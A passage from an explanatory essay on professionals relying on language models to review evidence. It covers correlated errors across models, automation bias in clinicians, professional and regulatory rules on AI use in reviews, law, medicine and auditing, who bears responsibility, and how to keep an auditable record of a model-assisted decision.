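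Forecasting is closer to weighing uncertain evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Some of that correlation need not reflect a shared flaw, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have been wrong in the same direction. The range for people comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

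Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard for it, so this rate won't apply to current systems.

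Some evidence is more encouraging. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three models overlapped by only 16.1%, so models may share fewer mistakes when they check a specific requirement than when they answer a hard question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for choosing answers by a vote among models, although the gain depends on the models making different errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that one measure of disagreement between small models separated right answers from wrong ones with scores between 0.63 and 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

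Choosing models that differ more would help, but picking them from different companies is a poor way to do it. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same error correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's (0.40). Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Changing the type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised judging models and ordinary language models made mistakes in the same places.

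Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure the relevant difference between models from their writing. They tested how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together, as a zip program would, and adjusted for the characters each model used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess of shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the least alike, about half as much but still above chance.

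In the ophthalmologist's case, two models would also share the ten documents. If both give extra weight to repeated text, both will probably count the press release, the news story and the blog post as support. She will learn more by giving the second model the sources without the first model's conclusion and asking narrow questions, such as which documents report the same patients and what the strongest evidence is against a two-year interval. She can then read the sources herself wherever the answers conflict with the report.

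### Forming a view before reading the answer

If she sees a confident recommendation first, she may read the sources as confirming it. Before opening the report, she could write down how likely she thinks it is that the longer interval is safe and what evidence would change her mind. For the decisive studies, she could read the results table before the model's description of it.

The experiments on physicians suggest that answering before seeing the model's answer isn't enough by itself. In Chanda and colleagues' study, everyone answered before seeing the dermatology assistant's answer, yet they still often gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. The study had no group that saw the assistant's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. Penda's clinical officers also write their own assessment first, but the studies there compared them with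 officers who had no tool, not with officers who saw its advice first.

A first opinion can be hard to give up, as it was for the experienced radiologists who dismissed correct advice. Forming an opinion first may therefore lead people to keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

On Chanda and colleagues' totals, the second effect could easily cancel the first. The physicians abandoned 23 right answers and corrected 110 wrong ones. If a further measure to make them think for themselves had halved the number of right answers they abandoned, it would have saved about 12. But if it had also prevented just over one in ten of the corrections, there would have been no net gain. The balance would be better for a specialist in her own field, who has more right answers to lose.

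The time this takes depends on how much of a view she forms. She can write down a probability in a minute, but it may only record what she already believed. An informed view requires reading some of the evidence, which is part of the work she delegated. A reasonable compromise is to read the two or three decisive studies first and note how much she trusts each. If the model's report then gives one of them much more weight than she did, she should go back to the paper rather than ask the model to justify the weight, because it will produce a persuasive explanation whether or not the weight was right.

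## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

If the ophthalmologist switches her patients to examinations every two years and one of them goes blind, she will have to explain the decision. She can't blame the model, because software has no legal personality and nobody can sue it or strike it off a register. Most professional bodies' AI rules hold the person who signs responsible. The rules differ on what that person must check, and few address whether the sources are credible.

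### Evidence reviews

The most detailed rules apply to people who write systematic reviews. A group that began with researchers from Cochrane and two other organisations produced recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the group posted a first version in September 2024, expanded it to three papers in 2025 and has since submitted it to a journal.

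RAISE is not binding, but Cochrane and three similar organisations have based a joint policy on it for anyone who publishes a review with them. Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025) set out its terms in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*. Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and have to show that the tool doesn't compromise the review's rigour. They should declare any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as rating risk of bias, combining data from several studies or grading the certainty of the evidence. They generally don't need to declare using AI to correct spelling.

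This policy does cover the quality of evidence, but it is less clear how well a tool has to perform. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, writes that RAISE currently recommends "proceed with mitigations" for every tool based on a language model. This means that either a person verifies the output or the reviewers test the tool within their own review. Flemyng adds that nobody has agreed what counts as good enough.

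A Cochrane study called CESAR, which will try AI tools on about 15 review updates, therefore had to set its own limits. It will drop a screening tool that finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or an extraction tool with more than 3% major errors. Its targets are 95% and 2%. People don't always meet those targets. The graduate researchers in the otto-SR comparison kept 81.7% of the relevant studies, and manual extraction in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial had 2.7% major errors, though the studies may not define a major error in the same way. CESAR has no limits for appraisal or synthesis, where models have done worst.

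RAISE gives the least support to the task the ophthalmologist wants done. One of Thomas and Hair's slides reads "Summarisation is not synthesis". *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide to RAISE from Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, explains that synthesis involves considering whether studies can validly be combined and testing whether the result is robust, and that a model does neither when it summarises text. On the company's reading, RAISE classes language models as "not acceptable" for combining numerical results across studies and advises against using them to interpret findings across studies.

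That reading suits the company, whose own meta-analysis tool is ordinary rule-based software. The joint policy also lists synthesis among the uses that authors should declare, which suggests that the four organisations haven't banned it. But the caution is reasonable given how often models drew the wrong conclusion from the studies behind Cochrane reviews. *Evaluating new LLM based tools*, a presentation from the EPPI-Centre, a London research centre that helps to lead RAISE, similarly criticises AI tools whose output looks like a research report, because they don't appraise studies critically and they mix systematic reviews with primary papers. If a review already includes some of those papers, the tool may count the same data twice.

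### Lawyers and courts

Legal rules focus on what a lawyer files. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The American Bar Association applied existing duties like this one to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since the states discipline lawyers. Under the opinion, a lawyer should correct a filing that leaves out controlling authority, as well as one that contains fake citations. A filing that accurately summarised three favourable decisions would still need correcting if it omitted a binding unfavourable one.

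Under the opinion, the amount of checking can vary with the tool and the task, and a lawyer who has had good experience with a tool may check less. An article in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance" for case research, because developers keep changing their tools and last week's experience may not predict today's reliability. A short run of correct answers is also weak evidence. The approach makes more sense for bulk work, such as the opinion's example of a lawyer who has a tool summarise many long contracts after testing it by hand on a smaller set. Even then, a sample could easily miss a clause that would ruin the deal.

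California's approach is stricter. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version and covers AI agents as well as chatbots. According to the law firm Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*, no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney hasn't personally read and verified. A database search can confirm that a case exists, but the lawyer has to read it to find out whether it supports the point it is cited for. Reading it doesn't show whether the model found the right cases.

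California's State Bar has also proposed changes to its binding conduct rules, after a request from the state's Supreme Court. LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) described them in May as far from final. Daily Journal's *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice* argues that they would create new grounds for sanctioning lawyers. Alabama's new formal opinion, by contrast, only explains how existing duties apply, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

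In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (June 2025) that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, then considered whether new rules were needed. It proposed that litigators declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. Written arguments would not need a declaration if they named the lawyer taking responsibility for them. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) would also exempt transcription and spell-checking from the declaration.

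The distinction makes sense because an opponent can look up a case cited in an argument, but can't tell from a witness statement whether software has strengthened what the witness remembered. Mosby (2026) notes in *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* that there are also proposals for expert reports, which would matter to the ophthalmologist if she gave evidence in a negligence case. None of this is law yet. The consultation closed on 14 April 2026, and a final report is due to follow.

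### Software that clinicians can check

American rules on clinical software put the duty on its makers. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, and so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it, if it meets four conditions. The fourth is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA's current interpretation is in the 29 January version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the one issued in final form on 6 January.

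The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the result as two categories of software, "device" and "non-device." A company may have to meet the device requirements if its software gives no basis for its advice. A clinician who never opens the explanation breaks no FDA rule, because the condition concerns what the software lets clinicians review.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended patients and the inputs the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review also lists data quality, data sources and limitations. These disclosures come closer to addressing evidence quality than most of the legal rules do, but they mainly describe the tool in general. The ophthalmologist also needs to know why, in one answer, the model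 gave two small clinic studies more weight than four large ones.

It is unclear whether ten links would count as the basis for a recommendation. She could open them all and still not learn how the model weighed them. A fluent conclusion with links would therefore fail the fourth condition on a strict reading but pass on a looser one. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI and patient-facing tools among the subjects the guidance does not address.

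The FDA recognises that access to the evidence is useless without time to read it, so software intended for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition. Covington points out that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical", so it's unclear whether the term covers decisions by a clinician with 11 minutes per patient.

The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that non-device software previously had to offer a list of treatments. The FDA will now also tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change may matter less than it seems, because a list can mislead clinicians even though it leaves the choice to them. In the experiment with American radiologists, a ranked list of diagnoses misled them more often than a single wrong answer did.

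### European law and audit standards

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it, and the article specifically mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

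A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. The duties will also exclude much of the work that professionals give to language models. For example, the high-risk list includes research tools intended for judges but not those intended for lawyers. A general chatbot that summarises papers for a doctor probably falls outside the list too, unless its maker intends it for medical use.

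Auditors have had a stricter standard for years, and it applies whether or not they use AI. International Standard on Auditing 500 requires them to consider whether information is reliable enough to use as evidence. Standard 230 requires them to keep a file that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on documenting AI tools in audits.

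| Rule | Who has to act | What record it produces | Is evidence quality covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint policy based on RAISE | Authors of reviews for the four organisations | A published declaration of the tool, version, date, purpose and limitations | Yes, including risk of bias and certainty |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | US lawyers (advisory) | The signed filing | Partly, through omitted authorities |
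| California's 2026 guidance | California lawyers | The signed filing | Partly, because the lawyer has to read each citation |
| Civil Justice Council proposals | Lawyers in English and Welsh civil courts | A named lawyer, and a declaration for trial witness statements | Mainly accuracy |
| FDA guidance | Software makers | Labelling and explanations within the software | For the tool's data and validation |
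| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Only indirectly, through human oversight |
| Auditing standards 500 and 230 | Auditors | A file that another auditor can follow | Yes |

### Blame without the means to check

A reviewer can fulfil a duty to check a model's work only if she has the time and access to do it. The ophthalmologist would need two or three days to appraise ten papers. If a rule required her to verify everything, she would have to stop using the model or sign without checking. If she signed, she would take the blame for any harm, even though the vendor decided how the model treats repeated claims and her employer decided how many patients she sees. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they hardly control, as the front of a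 car absorbs a crash.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, took the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies expect, and that the policies make faulty tools look safe. The experiments on clinicians give his argument some support. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted the wrong ones less than the correct ones.

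The objection is weak for checks that take minutes. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up the six cases before citing them. Nobody at the vendor knows whether the ophthalmologist's patients resemble the ones in the studies, so only she can check that. A professional who has no time to check can leave her current practice as it is. If the signer were not responsible, she would have little reason to look at the sources.

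A duty to check a model's appraisal of evidence fully amounts to a ban on delegating it, because checking whether the model weighed ten studies sensibly takes about as long as weighing them oneself. A fairer rule would hold the person who signs the decision responsible for what she can reasonably check and give the remaining duties to whoever can carry them out most easily.

The vendor is often best placed to find and fix a tool's faults. In an invented example, 500 clinics use the same tool, and each would need 20 hours to discover whether it counts a press release as a separate study. Together they would spend 10,000 hours. The vendor might need 200 hours to find out, and could then fix the fault for everyone. The vendor's advantage grows with each new customer.

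In their joint policy, the four organisations ask developers to publish how their tools work, how they tested them and where the tools do badly. The organisations can't compel a software company to do this, but they can refuse reviews that rely on an unproven tool. Flemyng writes that some developers made information public after reviewers contacted them.

Buyers can apply the same pressure. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* lists reasons to consider not adopting a tool, including performance claims that rest only on the developer's own tests, outputs that nobody can monitor or audit, and a developer who doesn't answer questions. A hospital's contract could require independent testing, outputs that can be monitored and audited, answers to the hospital's questions, and notice of every change of model.

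Employers control the time and training that checking requires. In *Ayinde*, the High Court called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures so that their lawyers comply with their duties. Green would go further and require an organisation to show that human oversight of a tool works before adopting the tool. A clinic could do this by planting errors in some practice reports and counting how many its doctors catch in the time they normally have. Few employers seem to measure this. In 2025, the Financial Reporting Council found that the six largest UK audit firms didn't formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

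The law on who is liable when AI causes harm is still developing. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) discusses a draft statement on this question from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes legal opinions on new technology. Such statements can guide judges but don't bind them. For now, most proposals for sharing responsibility are voluntary or don't yet apply, and the professional who signs off on a decision carries more of the risk than her control over the system justifies.

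### A record that someone else can follow

A good record protects the signer and helps whoever has to correct her mistake. The auditors' test is whether an experienced colleague who had no part in the decision could work out from the file how she reached it, and this test works in any profession. Cochrane's disclosure template already covers much of what the colleague would need, including the tool's name, version and date and any steps that people took to "review, verify, or override" its output.

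The ophthalmologist's record might look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can patients with early, stable retinopathy who take newer diabetes drugs safely wait two years between examinations? "Safely" means at most one extra patient in 1,000 losing their sight over two years. |
| Model and version | Product name, exact model version, date and settings. The full request and the full answer are attached. |
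| Search | Medical database searched on 5 October with the attached terms and filters. Web search by the model on the same day, with its log saved. |
| Sources | Ten documents, saved as files. Three repeat one conference abstract, which leaves seven studies. |
| Checks | Looked up all seven for retractions. Read the four larger studies and both clinic studies in full. Could not assess the abstract's method, because no full paper exists. |
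| Overrides | The model recommended two years. Rejected, because the larger studies found more sight loss and the model had counted the abstract four times. |
| Signatory | Name, role and date. Six hours available for checking. Review in 12 months, or sooner if a large study of the newer drugs appears. |

A professional should save the model's answer, because the same request may produce a different answer tomorrow and the vendor may withdraw the model. Asking the model for an explanation later is no substitute.

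If the clinic records each case where a doctor overrode the model's conclusion, and later notes whether the doctor or the model was right, it can start to estimate the error rates it needs to decide what to delegate. It should also record the cases where the doctor accepted the conclusion, or it will only learn about the disagreements.

The record should also include what she didn't check and how much time she had, even though a lawyer might worry that such an entry admits negligence. Without it, a later reader would assume she had checked everything, and an investigator would have no reason to ask whether the clinic had given her enough time.
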